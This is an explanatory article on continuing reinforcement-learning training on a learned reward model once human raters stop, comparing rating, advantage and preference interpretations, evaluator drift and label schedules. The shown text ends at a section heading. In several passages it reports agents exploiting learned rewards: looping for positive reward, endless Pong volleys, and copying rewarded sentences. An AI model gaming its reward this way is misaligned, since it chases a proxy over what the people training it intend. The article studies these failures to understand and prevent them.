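# Training an agent on a learned reward model after human feedback stops

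## What it means to keep training after the person has left

In human-guided reinforcement learning, a person watches a computer-controlled agent attempt a task and rates what it does, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to earn better ratings. Few people will watch for as long as the agent needs to train, so researchers often use the ratings to train a separate neural network, called the reward model, to predict how the person would rate a given piece of behaviour. The agent can then keep training on these predictions after the person has left.

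*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent to find a treasure in a maze within 15 seconds, when it could see only the parts it had already explored. For ten minutes, a volunteer watched its attempts and rated them continuously from bad to good by moving a mouse pointer within a rating window. Meanwhile, a network learned to predict the ratings from what the agent saw and did. Then the volunteer stopped, and the agent trained for another ten minutes on the network's predictions instead.

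During the first ten minutes, called the guidance phase, a person gives feedback while the agent trains. During the next ten, called the post-guidance phase, the agent keeps training on the reward model without new human feedback. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), a follow-up to the maze experiment, calls these the "human-in-the-loop phase" and the "post-human-guidance phase".

### The parts of a learning agent

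Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (in the maze, an overhead picture of the explored area), takes an action (the next point to walk to) and receives a reward, a single number. The maze's own reward was 10 points for reaching the treasure and minus 1 point for each step. Zhang and colleagues added the volunteer's rating to this reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

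"Over time" needs a definition, because an action can pay off late. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The maze experiment used a γ of 0.99, which makes a reward of 10 points fifty steps away count for about 6 points now. With a γ of 0.9, the same reward would count for about 0.05 points. With a γ of 0, only the next reward counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic.

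An agent cannot observe its future rewards, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate them. The policy network is called the actor. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. Averaging Q over the actions the policy would take gives V(s), the value of the state. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions with high estimates. Because the critic learns its estimates from past rewards, a person's ratings keep influencing the policy for a while after the person has left.

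The effects of the person's feedback also persist in the replay buffer, a store of past steps that the algorithm reuses for many updates. Resuming training properly takes more than a checkpoint, or saved copy, of the policy. Ji and Chen restarted their agents from checkpoints that also held the replay buffer and the internal state of the optimizer, the routine that adjusts the network's weights.

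### What a rating leaves behind

Researchers have interpreted a person's ratings, such as 0.7, in different ways, and the interpretation determines what the agent can still train on after the person leaves.

A rating can be read as a complete verdict on the action just taken. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) uses this reading in a framework called TAMER. A TAMER agent fits a model Ĥ(s, a) to the trainer's ratings and in each state takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects. The ratings therefore serve as labels for ordinary supervised learning. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaces the simple model with a deep network that takes screen images as input. After 15 minutes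 of feedback, its agent played the Atari game Bowling better than people did.

When a TAMER trainer leaves, the agent can keep acting, but its behaviour stops changing. The algorithm updates its model only on a nonzero rating, because a missing rating may mean that the trainer has quit. Deep TAMER also replays stored ratings at regular intervals, so its model could still come to fit those ratings more closely. The agent has nothing further to work out from the model, which already amounts to a policy and holds no more than that. Such a model can record that the agent should turn left at the second corner without recording that the purpose of the turn is to reach the treasure, so it is of little help when something blocks the usual route.

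A second reading is that people rate an action by comparing it with what the agent currently does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. The dog's moves were scripted. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third it took the passable route for everyone. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average rating for the same first step of the third round was 9.8 from people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen a passable one and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one. The experiment was short, and the workers had seen examples of their dog's level of behaviour beforehand, so it shows that the effect exists but doesn't measure how strong it would be over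 ten minutes of live rating.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the person's feedback in place of a learned critic. Each rating directly raises or lowers the probability of the actions just before it. COACH keeps no reward model, so the policy stops changing when the person leaves.

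If a trainer rates each action by its advantage over what the agent usually does, a reward model fitted afterwards to the ratings from the full session could score early, half-competent progress above the finished skill. Suppose that in some state three actions have true values of 0, 5 and 10. While the agent usually takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 0 = +5, and the trainer praises it. Later, when the agent usually takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5, and the trainer scolds it. Both ratings were right when the trainer gave them, but a model that sees only the state and the action has to average them, and the average depends on how long the agent spent at each stage. The trainer also stops praising the best action as the agent adopts it, because its advantage falls towards zero.

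Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran into a mild version of this problem when they gave COACH a deep network and a replay buffer. They weighted each replayed action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability when the agent took it. If the agent has mostly abandoned an action, the ratio is small and the old rating has little effect. But the weighting cannot turn an outdated positive rating into a negative one. In one task, patrolling the edge of a room in Minecraft, some updates from replayed feedback made the agent lapse and cut across the middle. It recovered after a few more updates, while the trainers were also giving extra feedback to correct such lapses, which they could not have done if they had left.

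The choice between these two readings matters in practice even while the person is present. MacGlashan and colleagues used many quick rewards to train a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so the model's estimate for staying still fell below its estimate for moving.

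The third reading treats the rating as reward to be summed over time. After the person leaves, the agent can keep looking for sequences of actions that nobody demonstrated or specifically praised. This reading also makes the agent sensitive to how generous the person was. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked at earlier sessions in which 46 people had trained agents, and found that 45 had given more positive reward than negative. Suppose the agent can walk in a circle that earns an average of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 points. That may be more than the agent would get for reaching the goal, which ends the episode and any further reward. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

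Their test of it is close to a pure post-guidance phase. They took reward models from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to rock its way up a hill, froze them, and trained new agents on each for 4,000 episodes. All 19 agents with γ = 1, and 18 of the 19 with γ = 0.99, ended with the worst possible score, never reaching the top before the time limit. Many had driven well for a while before their performance collapsed. For every reward model, the failing agent at γ = 1 collected more predicted reward per episode than the myopic agent at γ = 0, so someone watching only predicted reward would have thought training was going well.

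The ratings in that test came from people who had been training myopic agents, which may have encouraged them to reward each move. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second study, in a grid maze, where people trained agents at the same γ that the agents later used, and success again fell as γ rose. The problem mostly disappeared when reaching the goal returned the agent to the start without ending the task, so that finishing no longer cut off the reward. The treasure maze guards against the problem differently, by subtracting 1 point per step. If ratings stay between −1 and 1, as Ji and Chen describe them, an agent can't earn a positive total by wandering.

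An algorithm may not need to commit to one interpretation of the trainer's feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) proves that a variant of COACH with proper discounting converges whether the trainer gives one-step rewards, right-or-wrong labels or advantages. The proof assumes that the trainer sticks to one scheme without error and that the algorithm learns from live feedback, so it does not cover stored feedback given under changing standards. For the older algorithms, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), cites simulations in which convergence depended critically on whether the feedback matched the interpretation built into the algorithm.

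### Comparisons in place of ratings

Another kind of feedback avoids part of this problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal. If they said they could not compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair. Each remaining answer is a preference label.

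To learn from such labels, the reward model assigns a number to every step, and the numbers for a clip add up to a total R. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, turns two totals into a probability:

P(A beats B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Only the difference between the totals matters, as in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the higher-rated one wins.

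Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people actually gave as probable as possible. The measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all pairs:

loss = −[ y · ln P(A beats B) + (1 − y) · ln P(B beats A) ]

Here y is 1 if the person preferred A, 0 if the person preferred B, and 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the reward model gives the three steps of clip A 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, a total of 1.2, and the steps of clip B 0.1, 0 and 0.1, a total of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the person preferred A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the person preferred B, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the totals towards each other much harder. If the person called it a tie, the loss is about 0.81, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the totals are equal.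 Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

Comparisons suit a reward model that has to stay in use after the trainer leaves. In the example with values of 0, 5 and 10, the trainer's rating of the middle action changed sign as the agent improved, but that action is better than the worst one and worse than the best one at every stage of training. However, someone has to stop and compare clips, which a person rating a live agent does not do. Ji and Chen avoid this step by turning ratings given within a few seconds of each other into comparisons.

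Preference labels don't determine the overall level of the learned reward. Adding 1 to the reward model's output at every step changes the return but leaves every predicted preference between clips of equal length the same. In a task that ends at a goal, such a constant can bring back the positive circuits, so that the agent gains reward by wandering instead of losing it. Christiano and colleagues normalized the learned rewards to a mean of zero because the labels leave their level undetermined. When a task can end early, whoever continues training after feedback stops is choosing that level, even if unknowingly.

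### Old feedback, new behaviour

Whatever form the feedback takes, the reward model learns from behaviour the agent has already shown, but further training is meant to produce new behaviour. In the maze experiment, Zhang and colleagues held back one in five recorded trajectories to check the network's predictions. That is good practice, but the held-back trajectories come from the same ten minutes as the rest, so this check cannot show how the network will score an agent that has since become faster or found a trick.

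While a person is giving feedback, errors in the reward model keep getting corrected. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a general approach that separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. In its basic design, both happen at once with the user in the loop. Christiano and colleagues used the same arrangement. Their agent trained on the current reward model, people compared new clips of its behaviour, and their labels updated the reward model. If the agent found behaviour that the model overrated, a person could soon see a clip of it and mark it down. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting feedback during training stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. When training continues after feedback stops, it no longer has this correction.

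Training also favours behaviours that the reward model overrates. If the model scores one unfamiliar behaviour too low and another too high by the same amount, training makes the first less frequent and the second more frequent. The behaviour the model has to score increasingly differs from the behaviour it learned from, which researchers call distribution shift. How much harm this does depends a good deal on where training starts.

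### Where the training starts

In the maze experiment, the same policy continued training from a checkpoint after the person left. At first it behaved much as it had when the person last rated it, so the reward model's first predictions were about familiar behavior. Success here means that the agent improves on the score it had when the person left. Because the policy already reflects live feedback, a good final score is weak evidence about the reward model alone.

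Knox and Stone's hill-climbing agents, by contrast, started from scratch. A new policy begins with partly random behaviour and learns the task only from the frozen reward model, unless the environment also provides some reward. This is a stricter test of the reward model, since no earlier guidance can hide its faults. It is also harsher than many users need, because the new policy may reach situations that the original agent never entered and the person never rated.

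Fine-tuning differs again because it starts with a network that is already competent. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has learned to write before any reward model is used. Its state is the text so far, each action adds a word or part of a word, and a reward model fitted to people's judgements of earlier replies scores the result. A robot policy may similarly begin with skills copied from human demonstrations. Often nobody watches the policy as it learns, because people label a batch of outputs before training against the fixed reward model starts. Such a policy has less to discover than an agent starting from scratch in a maze, but it can lose abilities it already has, so the person running the training has to check for those losses as well as for any gain in the score.

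## Building a reward model from a short feedback session

In the maze experiment, the reward model had to be learned from ten minutes of ratings per volunteer, recorded as mouse movements. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict the ratings directly. Ji and Chen later used the same recordings but converted the ratings into comparisons before training. The recordings come from 50 volunteers, who each trained agents in three games: the treasure maze, a hide-and-seek game in which the agent chases an opponent through a maze, and a version of Atari Bowling.

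### Recording and predicting the ratings

Earlier systems for live feedback mostly gave evaluators buttons for good and bad. GUIDE's rating window instead records the pointer's position at every decision the agent makes, about twice a second, so evaluators can express degrees of approval without stopping to pick a button. However, they can't easily give no feedback. If an evaluator's attention lapses while the pointer is in the window, the system keeps recording the value at that position.

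A rating also refers to something that happened a moment earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. GUIDE shifts all ratings back by a fixed amount, 2 seconds (four samples) in Bowling and 1 second (two samples) in the other two games. Zhang and colleagues chose these values after trying the games themselves and used them for every volunteer. If a volunteer in the maze takes half a second longer than the shift allows, each rating is assigned to the step after the one it was meant for. In hide-and-seek, where the situation changes fast, volunteers with quicker reflexes trained better agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these volunteers' ratings matched the right moments more closely.

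During the guidance phase, the agent trains on the sum of the shifted rating and the game's own reward. Until the agent finds the treasure in the maze, the game's reward is the same at every step, so only the rating distinguishes a good step from a bad one.

The reward model learns to predict only the rating, without the game's reward. In the navigation games, its input is a trajectory of three consecutive images and the agent's actions. A three-layer image encoder, shared with the actor and the critic, extracts features from the images, and three more layers use them to predict the rating. Because the encoder is shared, freezing the reward model also requires freezing a copy of the encoder.

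The reward model trains alongside the agent, so it is ready whenever the person stops giving feedback. Zhang and colleagues held back one in five trajectories and used the model's error on them to decide when to stop training it. This method, called early stopping, keeps the network from memorizing individual ratings.

### When the evaluator's standard moves

GUIDE assumes that a fixed function links the agent's behavior to the rating it gets, but Ji and Chen doubt that evaluators behave this way. Early in a session, the evaluator praises the agent for exploring new parts of the maze because it looks like progress, but once the agent can find the treasure, the same exploration looks like a waste of time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of rewards that change during training, treats live human feedback as the clearest case of a reward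 that shifts because of the interaction itself.

A regression has to average such conflicting ratings, and the average can reverse the evaluator's own ranking. Suppose that an evaluator always prefers heading for the treasure to wandering. Early on, heading for the treasure earns 0.9 and wandering earns 0.6. Later, when the evaluator expects more, they earn 0.3 and −0.2. The agent's behavior also changes, producing 80 samples of wandering early and 20 late, but 10 samples of heading for the treasure early and 90 late. The average rating is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.44 for wandering and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 for heading for the treasure. A model fitted to these ratings gives a higher reward for wandering, which the evaluator never preferred. Early stopping does not prevent this, because the held-out trajectories contain the same mixture of ratings and the average is the best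 prediction for them too.

To show that something like this happens in real sessions, Ji and Chen mapped each evaluator's feedback. They passed the images through DINO, an existing network that turns similar images into similar lists of numbers. A method called t-SNE then placed similar trajectories close together on a flat map, and Ji and Chen coloured each point by its rating. If ratings depended only on what the agent was doing, nearby points would have similar colours. For most evaluators, high and low ratings are mixed together, though less obviously in Bowling. For one evaluator, Ji and Chen also picked eight trajectories per game and found each one's nearest neighbour on the map that was at least 100 time steps away. The paired images look nearly identical, but their ratings differ widely.

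The maps show that similar-looking behaviour received conflicting ratings, which is enough to cause problems for a regression, but they don't show that the passage of time caused the conflict. The colours show the ratings but not when the evaluator gave them, so a person who rated erratically from start to finish would produce the same speckled map. A badly chosen delay correction could also produce it. DINO may also place two trajectories close together even though one agent is walking towards the treasure and the other away from it, and t-SNE distorts distances when it reduces the data to two dimensions. If the evaluator's standards drift, near-identical behaviour should get closer ratings when it occurs seconds apart than when it occurs minutes apart. That would be the most useful comparison, but Ji and Chen looked only at pairs far apart in time.

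The dog-training experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues is better evidence that people's standards change, because it kept the rated step the same and varied only the dog's earlier behavior. Still, fatigue probably plays some part in long sessions. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) describes an earlier study on the same simulation platform in which volunteers spent about 40 minutes, ten on cognitive tests and the rest guiding agents through the three games.

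Someone running a session can separate these causes by showing the evaluator the same material more than once. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) did this with people choosing which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The sessions were spread over as much as two weeks, and each repeated six of the questions twice. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Models fitted separately to a person's answers from two sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Disagreement within a session is mostly noise, so any extra disagreement between sessions points to a change in the person. A live session could do the same on a smaller scale by playing a recorded clip twice near the start and twice near the end.

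Without repeated clips, a falling rating is ambiguous. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which tracks reviewers' scores of an AI agent over several months, points out that if all reviewers grow stricter together, their scores fall just as they would if the agent had got worse. Replaying a clip removes the ambiguity because the behaviour in it cannot have changed.

### Comparing behaviour that is seconds apart

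The method that Ji and Chen call Pref-GUIDE Individual leaves the drift unmeasured and tries to cancel it. A simple way to see how is to write a rating as

rating = quality of the behaviour − evaluator's standard at that moment + noise

Subtracting one rating from another cancels out the rater's standard if that standard hasn't changed between the two. Over a few seconds, it barely changes. For example, a standard that rises steadily by 0.8 over ten minutes rises by less than 0.01 in five seconds.

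The algorithm slides a window of ten consecutive samples, or five seconds, along the session. Within each window it compares every sample with every other, which makes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and marks the sample with the higher rating in each pair as preferred. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the rating range, the algorithm records a tie, since a difference that small may come from an unsteady hand. On a scale from −1 to 1, this threshold is 0.1.

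Four samples from one window, with ratings of 0.62, 0.58, 0.20 and −0.10, form six pairs. A label of 1 means the first sample in the pair is better, and 0.5 means a tie.

| Pair | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 and 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 0.62 and 0.20 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 0.62 and −0.10 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.58 and 0.20 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.58 and −0.10 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.20 and −0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |

A stricter evaluator whose scores were all 0.8 lower would have given −0.18, −0.22, −0.60 and −0.90, which produce the same six labels as the original scores. The reward model is then trained on these labels using the Bradley-Terry formula, with one score for each short trajectory.

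The labels drop information from the ratings. Differences of 0.30 and 0.72 both become a 1, and the labels don't show that the third sample earned mild approval while the fourth earned disapproval. The size of a preference is useful to a reward model. In the user studies of *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people answered ten questions about pairs of robot behaviours, and the reward functions predicted further answers better when people could say how strongly they preferred one option.

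The tie rule also applies the same threshold to every evaluator. Someone who moves the pointer only within a narrow band will produce mostly ties, and so will someone who has stopped paying attention and left the pointer still. Training on a tie pulls the reward model's two scores together, so an inattentive stretch trains it to score different behaviours as equally good. Ji and Chen acknowledge that one setting may not suit everyone and suggest a warm-up period to find a window length and a tie threshold for each evaluator.

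Ten minutes at two samples per second gives 1,200 ratings. The published algorithm moves the window forward one sample at a time, which produces 1,191 windows of 45 pairs each, or 53,595 dataset entries. Most of these are repeats. Each sample except the last few is compared with the nine that follow it, so there are only 9 × 1,200 − 45 = 10,755 distinct pairs. The five minutes of Bowling give 5,355 distinct pairs.

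Pairs of samples that are closer in time are repeated more often. Two samples half a second apart fall into nine windows together, while two samples 4.5 seconds apart share only one. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs of neighbouring trajectories, which are the hardest to tell apart because they may even have images in common.

Reusing ratings, which Ji and Chen present as a way to get more training data, produces more labels, but the evaluator still made only 1,200 judgements. Away from the ends of the session, each rating appears in 18 distinct pairs and 90 entries, so a single slip of the mouse can put 90 misleading entries into the dataset. Splitting the entries at random into training and test sets will also make the model look better than it is, because nearly every test pair will overlap with pairs in the training set. It is safer to set aside whole stretches of the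 session for testing before forming any pairs, much as GUIDE sets aside whole trajectories.

The windows also discard nearly all the information about how early and late behaviour compare. The 1,200 samples could form 719,400 pairs, but the algorithm keeps about 1.5% of them. It never directly compares the agent's clumsy search in the second minute with its competent search in the ninth. Because the windows overlap, a chain of comparisons does connect the two, but spanning those seven minutes takes more than ninety links, and an error in any link carries over to the rest. Placing early and late behaviour on a common scale therefore depends mostly on whatever similarities the network finds between them.

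This loss matters after feedback stops. For example, an agent might get stuck in corners only during the first three minutes. All the labels about getting stuck would then come from comparisons with other clumsy behaviour. If further training led the agent back into a corner, the reward model would have little direct evidence of how much worse that is than the skilled behaviour the agent has since learned.

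One can keep the long-range comparisons if the evaluator's standard is steadied at the source. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, had people score whole recorded attempts by simulated robots from 0 to 10 and then compared every attempt with every other, however far apart in training. With 100 scores, that gives 4,950 pairs. To keep people consistent, the interface shows similar attempts that they have already scored and lets them revise old scores. The method also keeps some of the size of each difference by softening the label:

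label for the better attempt = 1 − ½ × 1 / (difference in scores + 2)²

A difference of 1 gives a label of about 0.94, and a difference of 5 gives 0.99. This works only if the evaluator can stop and look back, which the maze volunteers could not do while the agent was running. Most of the experiments by Liu and colleagues also used a scripted teacher that derived its scores from the true reward. Such a teacher can make random errors, but it always applies the same standard, so these experiments don't show how well the interface limits drift in an evaluator's standard.

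### Combining 50 evaluators

Local comparisons don't account for differences between people. Some volunteers watched closely and rated carefully, while others rated erratically or lost interest, and a reward model trained on one person's session reproduces that person's rating habits. These habits are hard to correct for. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, one reviewer scored the same batches of work 0.79 standard deviations lower than another but flagged critical failures less often (2.0% against 5.0%), so adding a constant to the lower scores would not make their judgments agree.

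Ji and Chen's second method, Pref-GUIDE Voting, first trains a separate reward model for each of the 50 evaluators on that person's local comparisons. It then relabels the windowed pairs. All 50 models score both trajectories in a pair. A model's vote is 1 if it scores trajectory A higher, 0 if it scores B higher, and 0.5 if the two scores are closer than the tie threshold. The average of the 50 votes is the pair's new label. The method then trains a final reward model on these labels.

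If 30 models favour A, 10 favour B and 10 rate them equal, the label is (30 + 5) / 50 = 0.70. Researchers call this a soft label because it can take any value between 0 and 1. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of ln(0.70 / 0.30), or about 0.85, best fits a label of 0.70. If 48 models favoured A and two favoured B, the label would be 0.96 and the gap about 3.2. The final model therefore learns a stronger preference when more of the evaluators' models favour the same option.

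A binary majority vote would label both pairs 1. Training would then push the gap wider without limit in each case, although ten of the models in the first pair rated the other trajectory higher. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to AI, notes that soft labels preserve legitimate disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings. But they don't preserve all of it. If 25 models rate A higher and 25 rate B higher, the label is 0.5, the same as if all 50 rated the trajectories equal. The label also doesn't measure how much better one trajectory is. Fifty people who each find A very slightly better produce the same label as fifty who find B terrible.

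Ji and Chen also tried a simpler method, pooling all the comparisons and training a single model on them. It worked better than voting in Bowling but worse in the two navigation games. Each pair in the pooled dataset has only one label, derived from the person who watched it. Because every volunteer watched a different agent, most of the labels for clumsy behaviour come from volunteers whose agents learned slowly, and most of those for skilled behaviour come from volunteers whose agents learned fast. With voting, each volunteer's model counts equally on every pair.

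The drawback is that most votes are extrapolations. When the 50 models score a pair from one volunteer's session, 49 of them are scoring an agent that their own evaluator never saw. The tie threshold also means something different, because the algorithm now applies it to the models' scores, which have no fixed scale. If the threshold stays at 0.1, a model's vote counts as undecided only when the model predicts a preference weaker than about 52.5% to 47.5%.

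Averaging helps to the extent that the voters make different mistakes. If 50 voters were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, a strict majority would be right about 90% of the time, but if they all made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. The 50 volunteers read the same instructions and used the same interface with the same delay correction, so they probably share some errors. For example, if most of them mistakenly praise an agent for keeping busy, the majority vote will contain the same mistake.

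Pref-GUIDE Voting also counts all evaluators equally, which *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as the naive approach to learning from several trainers. Since the 1970s, statisticians have had methods for estimating each labeller's error rate without knowing the right answers. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies one such method to preference-based learning. It measures how often each pair of evaluators agrees across many questions, then gives more weight to people who tend to agree with the rest and little to people whose answers look random. The calculation assumes that evaluators make errors independently and that most of them share a goal. In simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15, it usually beat the majority vote, especially when reliability varied widely. It could also identify a minority that consistently wanted something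 different, which a plain average hides.

Such weighting would be easy to add to Pref-GUIDE Voting, where all 50 models already label the same pairs, but its effect is less clear. Ji and Chen found that in each game, models from the 15 volunteers with the highest cognitive test scores, 30% of the group, cast 30–31% of the winning votes, while models from the 15 with the lowest scores cast 29–30%. Both groups' models agreed with the consensus about equally often, so the test scores, at least, would be a poor basis for weighting.

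### Ratings or comparisons

Pref-GUIDE collects ratings because people can give them live, and trains on comparisons because Ji and Chen expect them to be more consistent. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published findings also favour comparisons, and they know of only one paper that argues the opposite. Comparisons are less prone to inflated scores and can separate two items that would both have received the top rating. But they take more effort, and Chhan and colleagues cite a study in which people's error rates on comparisons ranged from 12% to 37%.

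How people enter comparisons also makes a difference. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts trained simulated agents using a tool for comparing whole groups of behaviours and a standard tool for comparing two at a time. After 21 minutes of feedback with each, the average reward was 1,043 with the group tool and 648 with the standard one. The group tool produced a better policy in seven of the ten sessions.

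Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, argue for ratings because a comparison conveys very little and cannot express that both options are bad. In their method, R4, people sort clips into ordered classes such as bad, neutral and good. At each training step, R4 draws one clip from every class, ranks the clips by the reward model's predictions and penalizes the squared difference between each predicted rank and the clip's class. If the classes are 0, 1 and 2 and the model swaps the bad and neutral clips, the squared errors are 1, 1 and 0, and the loss is their mean, 2/3. Like Pref-GUIDE, R4 uses only the order of the ratings, but it compares clips from any point in training.

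In simulated control tasks, R4 ended with higher returns than three preference-based methods and an earlier rating-based method in four of six environments. Kharyal and colleagues counted one comparison as equal to one rating, so R4 did better even though the preference-based methods could use twice as many clips. But the feedback came from the environment's true reward, so the simulated evaluators never tired or changed their minds. In a study with eight people, R4 again did better than the earlier rating-based method, but the researchers did not test it against preference-based methods. The participants rated a fixed set of clips, which gave them less reason to raise their standards than watching an agent improve would.

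R4 partly accounts for changing standards. It divides bad behaviour into several fine classes while the agent is still poor, then merges them once better behaviour appears. But its mathematical guarantees assume that every rating reflects one fixed reward function without error. If an evaluator rates one clip good in the first minute and another neutral in the ninth, R4 can still rank the two in the wrong order.

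Fageot and colleagues propose using both ratings and comparisons. Their model treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary one exactly at the evaluator's threshold for approval, and it estimates that threshold from the data. In tests on synthetic data, the combination beat either kind of feedback alone when the order of the best items mattered most and an algorithm chose which of them to compare. The best items matter a great deal after feedback stops, because an improving agent spends more and more of its time among them.

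The threshold in their model is fixed for the whole dataset. A threshold that could change during a session would directly represent the evaluator's changing standard, and a reward model could then use the early and late comparisons that Pref-GUIDE discards. Researchers who study exams and other human assessments already build models of this kind. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) estimates how a rater's judgement changes over the sequence of people they rate, including how sharply they distinguish good from bad as they warm up or tire. It also allows for anchoring, in which the quality of one performance affects the score of the next. Short windows would not remove anchoring, because it acts between consecutive performances.

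A model with a moving threshold would need to distinguish a stricter evaluator from a worse agent. One person's ratings of a constantly changing agent may not be enough for this, which is another reason to replay the same few clips during the session.

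## Ending the feedback and switching to the learned reward

GUIDE's volunteers stopped rating the maze agent after ten minutes because that was the time allotted, not because of the agent's behaviour or the reward model's accuracy. Someone planning a similar session can choose more carefully when to switch to the learned reward. They also have to decide what the agent keeps for the next phase, because even changing the source of the reward can disrupt training that was going well.

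### Labels at the start or throughout

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The agents did poorly. Careless labelling can't explain this, because a program labelled the comparisons by checking which clip had the higher true reward. In Pong, the agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long volleys that repeated the same strokes.

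A beginner at Pong often misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably showed many more misses than winning shots. Christiano and colleagues likewise blame distribution shift. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part can produce bizarre behaviour.

The full method kept collecting labels, but at a decreasing rate. In the Atari games, the labelling rate after T frames was roughly proportional to 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000), which falls to a half after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. The early labels gave the agent a usable reward from the start, and the later ones corrected it as new situations came up. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones carried enough weight. That suits a model that people keep correcting, but it's riskier just before freezing the model, because it no longer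 trains on the labels about the agent's earliest mistakes.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a similar schedule for a language model. Before the model wrote its nth training text, the researchers wanted to have this many labels:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training, N is the final number, and training lasts for 2 million texts. Of the labels collected after training starts, labellers supply three quarters in the first half of training and only 1% in the last tenth. Training pauses if labellers fall behind. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

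When N₀ equals N, all the labels are collected before the policy starts training, and the reward model stays frozen throughout that training. Ziegler and colleagues called this offline collection and compared it with the online schedule, using the same number of labels for both. Labellers from Scale AI, which had also supplied the training labels, then chose between the texts the two policies produced.

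| Task | Labels | Preferred online | Preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continuing a story vividly | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarizing news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The introduction to the same paper gives the online figure for the Reddit posts as 71%. Both numbers are uncertain because each compares single training runs. On the same posts, a model trained with 60,000 online labels lost 40% to 60% to one trained with 30,000, so chance differences between runs can be nearly as large as the apparent benefit of online labels. Still, online collection did better on both summarizing tasks, and the offline model often wrote inaccurate summaries. The style tasks needed few labels and little new skill, which may be why late labels didn't help there.

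With online collection, some of a poor labeller's answers had already trained the reward model by the time Ziegler and colleagues identified that person. They also failed to notice in time that labellers were rewarding copied sentences, and the online model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. They concluded that batches would be a better compromise. In each round, people label a batch, the reward model trains on it, and the policy then trains while the reward model is frozen. This creates a short post-guidance phase, after which people label the new behaviour and the reward model can be corrected.

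### The same labels, a later stop

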